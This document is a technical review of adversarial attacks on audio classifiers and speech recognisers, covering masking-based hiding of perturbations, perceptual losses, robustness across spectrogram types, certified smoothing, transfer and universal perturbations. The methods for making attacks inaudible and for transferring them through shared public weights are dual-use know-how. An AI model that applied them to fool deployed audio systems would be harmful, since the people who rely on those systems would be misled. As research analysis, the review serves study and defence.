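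The listening page *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples* has clips that let visitors compare the usual measure with the new one. A perturbation at −32 dB by the usual measure is at −7 dB by the new one. The two measures also rank the examples differently. The perturbation at −30 dB by the usual measure is at −13 dB by the new one, while the one at −35 dB, which is quieter by the usual measure, is louder by the new one, at −8 dB.

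#### Why 44 dB can sound worse than 15 dB

Koerich and colleagues report SNRs of 42.7 and 44.2 dB for mel spectrograms, but these figures leave out the error from rebuilding the sound. That error has about 37 per cent of the music's amplitude, while the attack has only about 0.7 per cent. The attack is therefore about 34 dB quieter than the rebuilding error, which probably masks it. A listener who compared the result with the original would hear that the recording had been altered, but almost all of the change would come from rebuilding. With STFT spectrograms, where the SNRs were 14.6 and 20.2 dB, almost all of the change comes from the attack.

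### Auditory masking

A loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible, as when a passing train drowns out a conversation. Hearing researchers call this masking. It happens because the inner ear sorts sound into overlapping frequency bands, and adding a weak sound to a strong one in the same band makes little noticeable difference.

Masking is strongest when the two sounds are close in frequency. A loud sound hides quieter ones above its frequency better than those below it. It can also hide quieter sounds that occur up to roughly a tenth of a second after it stops or a few milliseconds before it starts. MP3 encoders save space by storing the masked parts of a recording less accurately.

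An attacker can use the same kind of model to calculate how strong a perturbation may be in each part of a spectrogram:

1. Compute the level of each frequency in a short slice of the original recording, assuming some playback volume.
2. Group the frequencies into bands about as wide as those of the ear, roughly 100 Hz at low frequencies and about a fifth of the centre frequency at high ones.
3. For each strong component, set a threshold somewhat below its level, and let the threshold fall off on both sides, more slowly towards higher frequencies.
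4. Combine the thresholds of all the components, and don't let the result drop below the quietest sound that people can hear at that frequency in silence.

Take a single tone at 70 dB. Suppose the model sets the threshold 10 dB below the tone in its own band, and lets it fall by 27 dB in the band below and by 15 dB for each band above. (Real models use more detailed curves.) The table compares two perturbations, one with the same level in all four bands and one that stays 1 dB below the threshold:

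| Band | Threshold | Even perturbation | Shaped perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One below the tone | 33 dB | 40 dB, audible | 32 dB |
| The tone's own band | 60 dB | 40 dB | 59 dB |
| One above | 45 dB | 40 dB | 44 dB |
| Two above | 30 dB | 40 dB, audible | 29 dB |
| SNR over the four bands | | 24 dB | 11 dB |

According to this model, the perturbation at 24 dB is audible and the one at 11 dB is not, so the 20 dB rule misclassifies both.

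This also affects how we interpret the 10.6 dB estimate for an image-sized step. A perturbation made on a decibel scale is proportional to the recording in every spectrogram cell, so most of its energy falls where the recording can mask it. It will usually be less noticeable than white noise at the same SNR, but it may still be clearly audible around pure tones, which mask noise poorly.

#### Hiding perturbations from people who use speech recognition

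Researchers began using masking in attacks on speech recognition in 2018 and 2019. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr and colleagues computed hearing thresholds for the original recording and used them to put the perturbation where it would be least noticeable. They had listeners rate the sound quality in a MUSHRA test, in which people score several versions of a recording against the original. Vadillo and Santana report that the adversarial versions scored considerably lower than the clean ones. They add that MUSHRA is mainly for intermediate sound quality, and that other tests are better suited to small impairments.

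Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, put the threshold directly into the quantity that the attack minimises:

L(x + δ, t) + α · mean of max( P[m, u] − θ[m, u], 0 )

Here L is the loss for the transcription t that the attacker wants, P[m, u] is the level of the perturbation δ at frequency m in slice u, θ[m, u] is the masking threshold, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The second term penalises only the part of the perturbation that rises above the threshold. In the four-band example, the even perturbation exceeds the threshold by 7 dB in one band and 10 dB in another, so reducing those two lowers the penalty. The search can raise the other two to the threshold without adding to the penalty. Limits on L2 or SNR don't allow this, because they count all of the perturbation's energy, including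 the part below the threshold.

The result depends on what the attack has to survive. When the altered file goes straight to the recogniser, Qin and colleagues describe the perturbations as effectively imperceptible, on the basis of a human study. They also made versions meant to keep working after playback in a room, which needs larger perturbations. For these, they compared attacks with and without the masking term:

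| Listeners' judgement | Clean audio | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in the recording | 6% | 100% | 83% |
| Correctly picked the original from a pair | – | 97% | 89% |
| Judged it different from the clean audio | – | 95% | 71% |

Masking clearly helped, but most people still heard something. Qin and colleagues note that nobody had made completely imperceptible adversarial examples for images in the physical world either.

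*Dompteur* uses the same idea as a defence. It removes sounds that people can't hear before the recogniser processes the recording, so an attacker can no longer hide the perturbation in them. The researchers first used segmental SNR, which averages the SNR over short slices. They say it accounts for pauses better than an SNR for the whole clip, but only roughly approximates what listeners perceive. They also ran a MUSHRA listening test, with two sets of recordings each of speech, birdsong and music, and concluded from the ratings that the defence forces perturbations into the audible range.

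### Perceptual losses for sound classifiers

None of the attacks on music, environmental sounds or sound events described so far uses a masking threshold. Koerich and colleagues suggested adding perceptual considerations in future work. Prinz and Flexer mention the masking attacks on speech recognition but used their multi-scale loss instead:

Σ ( ‖Xᵢ − X̂ᵢ‖₁ + ‖log Xᵢ − log X̂ᵢ‖₁ ), summed over the six lengths i

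Xᵢ and X̂ᵢ are the spectrograms of the original and altered recordings at window length i, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences over all cells. At the sampling rate used, 16,000 samples per second, the shortest window covers 4 milliseconds, which is short enough to locate a click precisely. The longest covers 128 milliseconds, which is long enough to separate a faint tone from others close to it in frequency.

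The logarithmic term penalizes changes more heavily in quiet passages than in loud ones. Raising a magnitude from 0.001 to 0.002 adds 0.001 to the first term and 0.69 to the second, while raising one from 1 to 1.001 adds about 0.001 to each. The total penalty for the same increase is therefore almost 350 times as large in the quiet cell. A squared L2 norm would penalize a given change to a sample equally in a pause and in a loud passage.

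Unlike a masking threshold, this loss treats each cell in isolation. It gives the same penalty for changing a quiet cell just above a loud tone in frequency as for changing an equally quiet cell in a pause, although listeners would hear only the second change. It also penalizes changes at 100 Hz and 3,000 Hz equally. An attack with a masking threshold could put more energy near loud components and less where listeners would notice it.

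The results don't show whether the multi-scale loss makes the attack harder to hear. Average SNRs were somewhat lower than with the L2 norm, as expected, because the multi-scale loss doesn't minimise the perturbation's energy. The adversarial recordings could still sound better, but only a listening test could show this.

#### Measures that imitate a listener

Some researchers use automatic measures in place of listeners. *FoolHD* (2020), an attack on speaker-identification systems, reports two. The first is PESQ, the speech-quality measure that Masuyama and colleagues used for rebuilt speech. The second, which the paper calls just noticeable difference, compares a neural network's internal representations of the original and altered recordings. The network was trained on pairs of recordings whose similarity people had judged. In preliminary experiments, this second score ranged from 0 for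 identical files to about 5 for a recording compared with random noise.

PESQ was designed for speech, so a PESQ score for a dog bark or a drum means little. A learned measure can cover other sounds if its training data included them. But the measure is itself a neural network, so an attack that minimises its score directly may find a change that scores as tiny but that people hear clearly.

*Perception-Aware Attack* (2022) models how people perceive altered music and looks for changes they will accept, rather than keeping a noise-like perturbation as small as possible. This seems a more natural aim for music, where a slightly different performance may bother people less than a faint hiss.

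Audibility matters more against some defenders than others. In *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) object that most research assumes a defender who can only listen to the recordings. They also argue that researchers can't really verify imperceptibility, because it depends on the listener's training, the equipment, the volume and the background noise. A defender with software might detect a perturbation that no listener notices. In many other settings, nobody compares the recording with an original, and faint background noise wouldn't raise suspicion.

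Recent work on sound classifiers rarely includes listening tests. Bhattacharya and colleagues report none for their codec attack. Dettmer and colleagues judged the audibility of their filters only from their own examples, and they ask for a study like Vadillo and Santana's. Vadillo doubts that a single formula will replace such studies. In an account by the University of the Basque Country, he says that finding a mathematical measure of auditory perception is still an open problem, and that different types of audio will probably need different measures.

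## Does the choice of time-frequency representation change how easily a classifier is fooled?

Besides STFT and mel spectrograms, researchers often give sound classifiers mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCC) or wavelet spectrograms. Each turns the same recording into a different array, and some of these arrays might be easier to exploit than others.

### Cepstral coefficients and wavelets

To compute MFCCs, a system takes a log-mel spectrogram and applies a discrete cosine transform to each column:

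c[k] = aₖ · Σ S[b] · cos( πk(b + ½)/B ), summed over the bands b from 0 to B − 1

S[b] is the log-mel value in band b, B is the number of bands and aₖ is a scaling constant. The first coefficient measures the overall level, the next few describe the broad shape of the spectrum, and later ones describe finer ripples. Systems usually keep only the first 13 to 40, which discards most of the fine detail.

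A small array should make attacks harder, because tiny changes have fewer values to add up across. Changes to the waveform that affect only the discarded coefficients also don't help the attacker. But the cosine transform is linear, so gradients pass through it easily, and changing one coefficient alters every band at once.

A wavelet spectrogram compares the recording with stretched copies of one short wave, the mother wavelet ψ:

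W(s, τ) = (1/√s) · ∫ x(t) · ψ((t − τ)/s) dt

where s is the amount of stretching and τ the position in time. Short copies locate high-frequency events precisely in time, and long copies separate low frequencies that lie close together. The classifier receives the magnitudes of W.

The papers discussed here call this the discrete wavelet transform (DWT). The standard DWT gives about one number per sample, but theirs produces a dense image in which neighbouring cells overlap heavily. As with an STFT spectrogram, most cell-by-cell changes produce an image that doesn't correspond to any sound.

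### ResNet-18 on four representations

Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2020), in *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness*, trained the image network ResNet-18 on MFCC, STFT and DWT arrays of environmental sounds. Their 2022 paper, *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*, reported the same figures and added mel spectrograms and more networks, so it is not an independent replication.

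They used UrbanSound8K, ESC-50 and ESC-10, a 400-clip subset of ESC-50 with ten classes. They tried several settings for each representation, such as different sampling rates or slice lengths, and trained a separate network for each. Then they edited the arrays with FGSM, DeepFool, both versions of BIM, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner. The table takes the most accurate setting on each dataset and averages the last two columns over the datasets:

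| Representation | Accuracy, ESC-10 | Accuracy, ESC-50 | Accuracy, UrbanSound8K | Fooling score, mean of six attacks | Gradient computations per batch, six attacks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 73.2% | 70.2% | 71.3% | 0.974 | 3,100 |
| STFT | 85.2% | 84.5% | 92.2% | 0.973 | 3,900 |
| Mel | 84.7% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 0.961 | 4,200 |
| DWT | 85.7% | 86.0% | 94.7% | 0.934 | 7,100 |

The difference between fooling scores of 0.93 and 0.97 means little, because the score is an "AUC" with the same ambiguity as in the work of Sallo and colleagues, and the attackers again had no limit on the perturbation. A separate comparison of wavelets in the same paper lists DWT networks with identical accuracies on ESC-10 and ESC-50, but with fooling scores about 2 points higher. That comparison may average over different settings, but the discrepancy is still more than half as large as DWT's advantage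 over STFT.

The representations differ more clearly in how much computation an attack needs. Attacking DWT classifiers took 1.8 times as many gradient computations as attacking STFT classifiers on average, though only 1.4 times as many on UrbanSound8K. The Carlini-Wagner attack accounts for about two thirds of these computations. The difference offers little protection, because an attacker can run the computer for twice as long.

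For one dog bark, Esmaeilpour and colleagues also list the size of each perturbation. The L2 norms, averaged over the five attacks for which they give one, are 0.86 for MFCC, 1.16 for STFT and 1.66 for DWT. This would be better evidence than the gradient counts if one unit meant the same amount of sound in all three arrays, which it does not. (For JSMA they give L0 values such as 1.18, which cannot be right, since L0 counts changed cells.)

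The largest effect in the paper came from drawing the spectrograms in a colour scheme based on hue, saturation and brightness, which lowered the fooling scores to between 0.61 and 0.88. Accuracy also fell, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Because the attack had no size limit, a low score suggests that the search got stuck rather than that no perturbation existed. Hue may be the reason. It is an angle, so the two ends of its scale are the same red, but an attack that follows gradients cannot easily jump from one end to the other.

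### Are more accurate classifiers easier to fool?

Esmaeilpour and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness are inversely related. Their tables support this when the representation stays the same. In all 12 combinations of representation and dataset, the most accurate setting also had the highest average fooling score. The gap between the most and least accurate settings was usually small, from 0.2 to 4.8 points, but the pattern is too regular to be chance.

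When representations are compared with each other, higher accuracy goes with lower vulnerability, the reverse of the claimed trade-off. DWT was the most accurate on every dataset and had the lowest fooling score and the highest attack cost, while MFCC was the least accurate and had the highest fooling score. Varying the number of cepstral coefficients gave a similar result. Networks given 13 coefficients were about 14 per cent less accurate than those given 20 or more, and the researchers describe them as extremely vulnerable.

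They say the inverse relation extends to other networks, but the results for those networks are mixed. AlexNet was 8.2 points less accurate than ResNet-18 and its fooling score was 12.1 points lower, which fits the claim. SB-CNN, a small network designed for environmental sounds, was 9.5 points less accurate, but its fooling score was only 2.2 points lower.

One of their explanations is that a more accurate network has learned better boundaries between classes, which somehow gives the attacker a wider area to search, but the experiment does not test this. The safest reading is that tuning a spectrogram for accuracy did not make these networks harder to fool, and that accuracy does not predict which representation will be more robust.

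### Support vector machines on wavelet features

In *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, a 2019 study by the same group, changing the classifier had a much larger effect than changing the time-frequency representation. The proposed system uses a support vector machine (SVM), which separates classes with the widest margin it can find. The system first sharpens a wavelet spectrogram, halves its size and smooths it with a denoising network. It then describes small patches by the directions in which their brightness changes, groups similar descriptions, and gives the result to the SVM.

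The researchers compared this system with a plain linear SVM and two deep networks, on wavelet spectrograms and on a "pooled" array that adds STFT, MFCC and a third representation together. The averages over both arrays and three datasets are:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Fooled by attacks made for deep networks | Fooled by attacks made for SVMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 81.2% | 95.2% | 52.6% |
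| AlexNet | 79.2% | 94.4% | 54.8% |
| Linear SVM | 64.5% | 66.7% | 93.8% |
| Proposed SVM system | 75.1% | 50.6% | 61.9% |

Each classifier performed poorly against attacks designed for its type of model. The proposed system's 50.6 per cent fooling rate comes from perturbations computed on AlexNet and GoogLeNet and then transferred to the SVM. This rate appears to count every misclassified adversarial example, including those made from clips that the classifier already misclassified before the attack. On ESC-50, the system misclassified about 40 per cent of unaltered clips, so the transferred perturbations added only about 10 points.

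The 61.9 per cent is harder to interpret. One of the two attacks behind it changes the labels of the training data, not the recordings, so it is not a perturbation in the sense used here. The other moves the input along the SVM's gradient, but its formulas omit the patch descriptions and the grouping, which are difficult to differentiate. An attack that accounted for those steps might do much better.

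Within each classifier, attacks made for deep networks succeeded about equally often on the pooled and wavelet arrays. They fooled GoogLeNet 94.5 per cent of the time on the pooled arrays and 94.0 per cent on the wavelet arrays, and they fooled the proposed system 48.7 and 49.6 per cent of the time, respectively.

The study offers some evidence that smoothing helps. Leaving out the denoising network reduced robustness by 6.3 points against deep attacks and 9.2 points against SVM attacks. But GoogLeNet also received the smoothed wavelet spectrograms, and the attacks still fooled it almost every time because the attacker computed the perturbation on the array after smoothing.

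### Does the same epsilon mean the same thing?

The same perturbation limit ε does not allow the same change in every representation, even for two versions of one spectrogram. Suppose one version uses plain magnitudes and the other uses decibels over an 80 dB range, both are scaled from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.01. On the decibel version, an attacker can change any cell by up to 0.8 dB. On the plain version, the attacker can change the loudest cell by only about 0.09 dB, but can double the magnitude of a cell 40 dB quieter or reduce it to zero.

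For MFCCs, the effect of a given change on magnitude depends on which coefficient is changed. With 64 mel bands and the usual scaling, the first coefficient is 8 times the average log-mel value. Adding 0.1 to it raises every band by 0.0125, or about 1.3 per cent in magnitude if the values are natural logarithms of magnitude. With the same ε, an attacker who edits the log-mel array directly can change the overall level eight times as much, on the logarithmic scale, as one who edits the MFCCs.

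Resizing caused a further problem in the ResNet-18 experiments by removing any protection that the small size of MFCC arrays might have offered. Esmaeilpour and colleagues stretched or shrank every array to 128 by 128 cells. With 20 coefficients and their step of 1,024 samples, a five-second clip sampled at 22.05 kHz has about 2,160 MFCC values, which stretching turns into 16,384 cells. The attack could then change each cell separately, although almost none of the results would be a stretched version of any real MFCC array.

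They also describe spectrograms and waveforms as convertible into each other, but 20 coefficients are even harder to turn back into sound than STFT magnitudes. We don't know how many of the attacks would have survived conversion back to sound.

A fair comparison would use the same recordings, sampling rate and network for every representation, and compute every perturbation on the waveform so that all of them are measured in the same unit. Researchers could then report either the success rate at a fixed SNR or the SNR at which each recording's predicted label changed. They would also have to train several networks per representation to see how much the results vary by chance.

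### Guarantees instead of attacks

Randomized smoothing can prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes a classifier's label, whereas an attack can only show that the classifier fails. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) calls it the state-of-the-art certifiable method for images when perturbations are measured by their L2 norm. *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) examines what these guarantees mean for sound.

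The method adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, classifies every noisy copy, and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, then the vote comes out the same for every input within an L2 distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies, measured from the middle (about 1 for p = 0.84 and 2 for p = 0.977). Moving the input by a small distance moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance, and the old and new clouds overlap too much for the majority to change. The guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, but it applies to the vote and not to the original classifier.

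Park and colleagues tested a small CNN that computes a log-mel spectrogram from a waveform. They used clips from SpeechCommands and ESC-50, with 10,000 noisy copies per clip and a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate. With noise of σ = 0.02 on the waveform, 92.1 per cent of the spoken words and 65.5 per cent of the environmental sounds got the right label with a certified radius above zero. The median certified radius was 0.064 for both, equivalent to an SNR of 65.9 dB for the words and 72.9 dB for the environmental sounds.

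These medians reflect the limits of the test more than the robustness of the classifier. Even when all 10,000 copies get the same label, the highest p that the test can establish is 0.001^(1/10,000), or 0.9993, which gives R = 3.2σ. The median was 3.2σ at every noise level and on both datasets, so at least half the clips had reached this ceiling. The loudness was the same in both datasets, so the 7 dB difference between them comes entirely from ESC-50's clips being five times as long. Stronger noise might well have certified larger perturbations. But a perturbation at 65.9 dB has about a sixth of the amplitude of those that DeepFool needed at 50 dB on other networks, so the certificates don't cover realistic attacks.

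#### Where the noise goes

Adding the noise to the log-mel array rather than to the waveform gave 68.4 per cent on ESC-50, nearly 3 points better, and 91.6 per cent on SpeechCommands, slightly worse. Park and colleagues warn against reading the ESC-50 result as a gain in robustness, because the certification covers changes to the array, not to the sound.

A hiss faint enough to fall well within the radius of a waveform certificate can fall well outside that of a log-mel certificate, because taking the logarithm magnifies small changes in quiet passages. At σ = 0.02, the largest radius the test could establish in the log-mel array is again 0.064. Raising the energy of one nearly silent cell from a millionth to a ten-thousandth of full scale adds 4.6 to its natural logarithm, which is 72 times that radius.

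In a third version, they added noise of σ = 0.0025 to the waveform and then clipped every sample to between −1 and 1. The share of clips with a certificate fell from 92.3 to 80.1 per cent on SpeechCommands and from 68.7 to 53.7 per cent on ESC-50. The total change to the recording was 231 to 272 times as large as the noise. Little of that change came from the noise, although they present it as a change to the shape of the perturbation. Their SNRs imply that they had scaled each recording to a root-mean-square level of 1, so clipping at 1 heavily altered the recording itself. They are still right that the certificate in this version applies to a classifier that includes the clipping step.

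### Waveform input against log-mel input

The closest to a fair comparison is between two DenseNets that Subramanian and colleagues attacked using the same clips and methods, very probably through the waveform in both cases. Fooling the network with waveform input took perturbations 10 to 14 dB louder than fooling the one with log-mel input, even though the waveform network was less accurate (86.1 against 89.9 per cent). The log-mel network's sensitivity to changes in quiet bands may explain why quieter perturbations fooled it.

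Since two attacks agree, the difference is unlikely to be specific to one of them. But comparing two networks isn't enough to tell whether the difference comes from the input, the other layers, the training settings or chance. The four log-mel networks in the study differ among themselves by 5 to 6 dB, and the hardest of them to fool, the CRNN, is only 5 dB from the waveform DenseNet under the Carlini-Wagner attack.

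Esmaeilpour and colleagues also attacked several waveform networks and reduced their performance by only 30 per cent on average. The small drop probably reflects weak attacks, since DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner almost always fooled the waveform DenseNet.

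## Do the perturbations work on other models, on other recordings and after added noise?

An attacker who cannot compute a classifier's gradients can make adversarial examples on another network and hope that they transfer. Subramanian and colleagues tested this in 2019 with the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples they had made for five networks. They played each network the examples made for the other four, about 490 from each source. At most 10 per cent worked:

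| Examples made for | SNR | VGG13 fooled | CRNN fooled | GCNN fooled | Log-mel DenseNet fooled | Waveform DenseNet fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 52 dB | – | 5.9% | 6.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| CRNN | 49–51 dB | 5.7% | – | 4.9% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GCNN | 51 dB | 10.0% | 6.7% | – | 0.4% | 0% |
| Log-mel DenseNet | 55–56 dB | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.6% | – | 0.2% |
| Waveform DenseNet | 42–46 dB | 3.0% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 0.6% | – |

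In their follow-up on simple transformations, Subramanian and colleagues found that white noise changed 2.1 per cent of the labels of unaltered clips at 40 dB and 0.2 per cent at 60 dB. The transfer rates of 5 to 10 per cent between VGG13, CRNN and GCNN therefore exceed what noise would produce at these levels, but most of the other transfer rates do not.

Subramanian and colleagues conclude that networks with similar input and similar architecture share weaknesses. Their evidence on architecture is a single example, out of 490 made for the log-mel DenseNet, which was the only one to fool the waveform DenseNet. Similar input can't be the whole explanation either. The three non-DenseNet models take the same type of input as the log-mel DenseNet, but examples made for the waveform DenseNet fooled them two to three times as often as examples made for the log-mel one. The waveform DenseNet's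 perturbations were also about 10 dB louder.

### Why the smallest perturbations transfer badly

DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses one network's decision boundary, so the perturbation works on a second network only if that network's boundary is in almost the same place. The four-cell toy classifier had the weights (2, −1, 1, −3) and a score of 0.2. Suppose a second classifier has the weights (1, −2, 1, −3) and gives the same clip the same score. The DeepFool perturbation lowers the first score to −0.004 but the second only to +0.01, so the second classifier still labels the clip "siren".

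Suppose two linear classifiers give a recording equal scores, and their weight vectors are equally long and separated by an angle θ. The smallest perturbation that fools the first classifier has to be made 1/cos θ times as long to fool the second. In the toy case, cos θ is 0.93, so the perturbation has to be 7 per cent longer. If cos θ were 0.1, it would have to be ten times as long, which would lower the SNR by 20 dB.

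FGSM with ε = 0.03 fools both toy classifiers because it uses only the signs of the weights, which are the same in both. The choice of attack can therefore affect transfer as well as the size of the perturbation.

### Louder examples transfer more often

In 2020 Subramanian and colleagues took the louder, targeted Carlini-Wagner examples they had made for VGG13, at a little under 30 dB, and tested them on the other four networks. For each network, they counted only clips it had classified correctly before the attack, so its existing errors were not credited to the attack.

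| Network tested | Fooled in 2019, at 52 dB | Fooled in 2020, at about 29 dB | Gave the attacker's chosen label in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | 5.9% | 41.4% | 23.6% |
| GCNN | 6.3% | 43.9% | 30.6% |
| Log-mel DenseNet | 0.2% | 8.9% | 0.2% |
| Waveform DenseNet | 0% | 4.5% | 0.2% |

Transfer to the CRNN and GCNN rose about sevenfold. Loudness may not be the only reason, because the 2020 examples also had a much larger margin, as the attack aimed for a probability of 0.95 on the wrong label.

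The last column separates real transfer from the effect of noise. When the CRNN or GCNN made a mistake, it gave the label the attacker had chosen for VGG13 in 57 and 70 per cent of cases. The log-mel DenseNet did so in about 2 per cent of cases, which is what random choice among 40 wrong labels would give. White noise at 20 dB changed 13 per cent of labels in the group's other tests, and noise at 40 dB changed 2 per cent, so the DenseNets' error rates of 4.5 and 8.9 per cent are also within the range that noise at 29 dB might cause. For these two networks, the perturbation probably acted mostly as noise. (There may be exceptions, because it fooled the log-mel DenseNet on 41 per cent of electric piano clips.)

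Subramanian and colleagues attribute the difference to the input. VGG13, CRNN and GCNN all compute the same spectrogram, while the log-mel DenseNet moves its slices along by 128 samples instead of 512. But the first three networks also come from one team and share most of their design, which could also explain the difference. The CRNN, for example, is VGG13 with a different last stage. Training VGG13 on the DenseNet's spectrograms would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include this test. One preprocessing step hardly matters, since training VGG13 without standardising the data changed the transfer rates by only about 2 points.

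Before the attack, the networks had been less confident on the clips that transferred. The CRNN had given the original label an average probability of 0.59 for clips that later fooled it and 0.74 for the rest. (This correlation is described as positive in the paper, but it is negative by these figures.) SNR differed by only 1.5 dB between the two groups, with a standard deviation of about 6 dB.

### The much higher rates for ResNet-18

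Esmaeilpour and colleagues report that adversarial examples made for ResNet-18 transfer "considerably" to GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The transfer ratios between the three networks, averaged over six attacks and several budgets, range from 0.48 to 0.77. The means over all datasets and pairs of networks are 0.58 for MFCC, 0.62 for STFT and 0.69 for wavelet spectrograms.

These ratios are higher than anything Subramanian and colleagues found, and the experiments differ in ways that would all raise them:

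- The attacks had no effective limit on the size of the perturbation. In FGSM and BIM, ε went from 0.001 up to whatever the attack needed.
- Three of the six attacks, FGSM and the two versions of BIM, use gradient signs, and both FGSM and BIM-b can go well past the first boundary.
- All three networks read the same array of 128 by 128 cells, and the attacker edited that array directly.
- All three started from pretrained weights.

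Perturbation size and choice of attack could therefore explain the gap, but the paper doesn't report the sizes used in the transfer test or separate results for each attack. An average of 0.6 could mean that FGSM almost always transferred and DeepFool rarely did. Esmaeilpour and colleagues also don't define the ratio. If it includes every wrong answer, the MFCC figures include many errors the networks made without any attack, since ResNet-18 misclassified nearly 30 per cent of unaltered MFCC arrays.

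In the 2022 version of the study, Esmaeilpour and colleagues present the test as a way to find the most reliable representation, and favour MFCC because its examples transferred least. But both networks in each pair used the same representation, so the results don't show whether an example made on an STFT spectrogram would fool a network that takes MFCCs as input. Koerich and colleagues came closest to testing this. Their altered STFT spectrograms fooled a waveform network after conversion to sound, but at SNRs of only 15 to 20 dB.

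In *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, an earlier paper from the group, perturbations made for deep networks added only about 10 percentage points to the SVM system's ordinary error rate on ESC-50. The paper's claim that adversarial examples transfer between almost all kinds of model, from CNNs to SVMs and decision trees, is too strong for these results.

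### Transfer between image classifiers

Black-box attacks on images have succeeded more often. Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute model on the outputs of a hosted image classifier, and adversarial examples made with the substitute fooled that classifier 84 per cent of the time, about twice the best rate in the 2020 audio study. Subramanian and colleagues similarly trained VGG13 on the output probabilities of the log-mel DenseNet. The transfer rate to the DenseNet rose only from 8.9 to 12.2 per cent, and the DenseNet gave the attacker's label in 0.5 per cent of cases.

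One likely reason for the difference is that image networks mostly receive the same kind of input, a grid of pixels at some standard size. Designers of audio classifiers choose the slice length, step, number of bands and scaling, so two networks can receive quite different arrays from one recording. Subramanian and colleagues consider transfer in audio similar to transfer in images when the arrays match. The comparison is loose because success rates depend on perturbation size, and nobody matched the sizes across the two fields.

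#### Networks fine-tuned from the same public weights

Many current audio classifiers start from published weights, including the CNN14 and PaSST networks that Dettmer and colleagues attacked. An attacker can download the same weights and use them to compute gradients. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on speech recognition. They used four public models to make untargeted perturbations at an SNR of at least 27 dB, then tested the perturbed audio on versions of those models fine-tuned on Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. They did not query the fine-tuned versions when making the perturbations.

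The perturbations raised the fine-tuned models' average word error rate from 16.4 to 92.6 per cent. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken, so extra words can push it above 100 per cent. On the public models themselves, the same perturbations raised it to about 136 per cent. Fine-tuning therefore left most of the public models' weaknesses in place, and Nafez and colleagues report that this was still true with as much as 1,000 hours of fine-tuning data.

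The percentages don't apply to sound classifiers, because a speech recogniser makes a long series of predictions and one early mistake can cause others. But the attack relies on shared weights, and a classifier fine-tuned from public AudioSet weights also shares weights with a public model. Keeping its final weights secret may protect it much less than you would expect from the low transfer rates between separately trained networks.

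### One perturbation for many recordings

Vadillo and Santana made a separate universal perturbation for each class of spoken command. Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, compared two ways to make a single perturbation that works across classes.

The greedy method, adapted from one for images, builds up a single perturbation, v, by going through a set of training clips. Whenever v doesn't fool the network on a clip, the method adds the smallest change that makes it do so, then limits v to a maximum size. It stops when v fools the network on 90 per cent of the training clips or after 100 rounds.

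The penalty method works on batches of clips and minimises

20 · log10 RMS(v) + c · max( Z_y(x + v) − max{ Z_j(x + v) : j ≠ y }, −κ )

where Z are the logits and y is the correct label. The first term is the level of the perturbation in decibels. The second is a version of the Carlini-Wagner penalty. With κ = 40, the setting for untargeted attacks, the penalty keeps rewarding v until a wrong label leads by 40, far beyond the boundary.

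Abdoli and colleagues used 1,000 training clips from UrbanSound8K and tested on 874 others. The five networks all take waveforms as input, but the last one in the table stacks the outputs of 227 band-pass filters into an array much like a spectrogram and passes it to the image network VGG19. The untargeted results were:

| Network | Greedy method: success, SNR | Penalty method: success, SNR | Penalty method: mean success on the other four networks |
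|---|---|---|---|
| 1D CNN, learned filters | 41%, 25.2 dB | 88%, 20.4 dB | 49% |
| 1D CNN, fixed ear-like filters | 74%, 22.9 dB | 86%, 20.6 dB | 52% |
| ENVnet-V2 | 67%, 25.0 dB | 83%, 18.7 dB | 47% |
| SincNet | 89%, 24.0 dB | 92%, 30.0 dB | 15% |
| SincNet + VGG19 | 84%, 26.4 dB | 87%, 23.6 dB | 24% |

The greedy perturbations worked on over 90 per cent of the training clips in every case, so the 41 per cent in the first row is mostly due to poor generalisation to new recordings. Like DeepFool, the greedy method adds only enough noise to move each clip across the decision boundary. The penalty method's larger margin made its perturbations more tolerant of differences between recordings, but it added up to 6 dB more noise on four of the networks.

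In the last column, louder perturbations again tended to transfer better. The one made for SincNet was the quietest and transferred worst, while the three loudest fooled other networks about half the time.

Targeted universal perturbations produced the chosen label for 85 to 97 per cent of clips on the networks they were made for. On other networks, those from the penalty method did so for only 10 to 25 per cent. Averaged over the ten possible targets, 10 per cent of clips already belong to the target class, so most pairs of networks showed little or no transfer. The greedy method's targeted perturbations transferred better, with a highest rate of 53 per cent.

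An attacker may not need many recordings. Abdoli and colleagues made perturbations from a single clip, one for each of the ten classes, and these changed the labels of 70 per cent of test clips on average, at 18.5 dB.

#### How loud were they?

The SNRs that Abdoli and colleagues reported may be too high. In most of the targeted results, the greedy method's perturbations have a peak exactly 18.416 dB below the recording's, which is a ratio of 0.12. Since 0.12 was the limit on v, every recording must have peaked at exactly 1. The method also required samples between 0 and 1, which suggests a scale on which silence lies near 0.5. If they computed the SNR on that scale, they counted the constant 0.5 as signal, which would add about 20 dB for a recording with a root-mean-square level of a tenth of full scale. In their listening tests, people could hear the noise but still recognised the original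 sounds. The perturbations worked poorly when played through the air.

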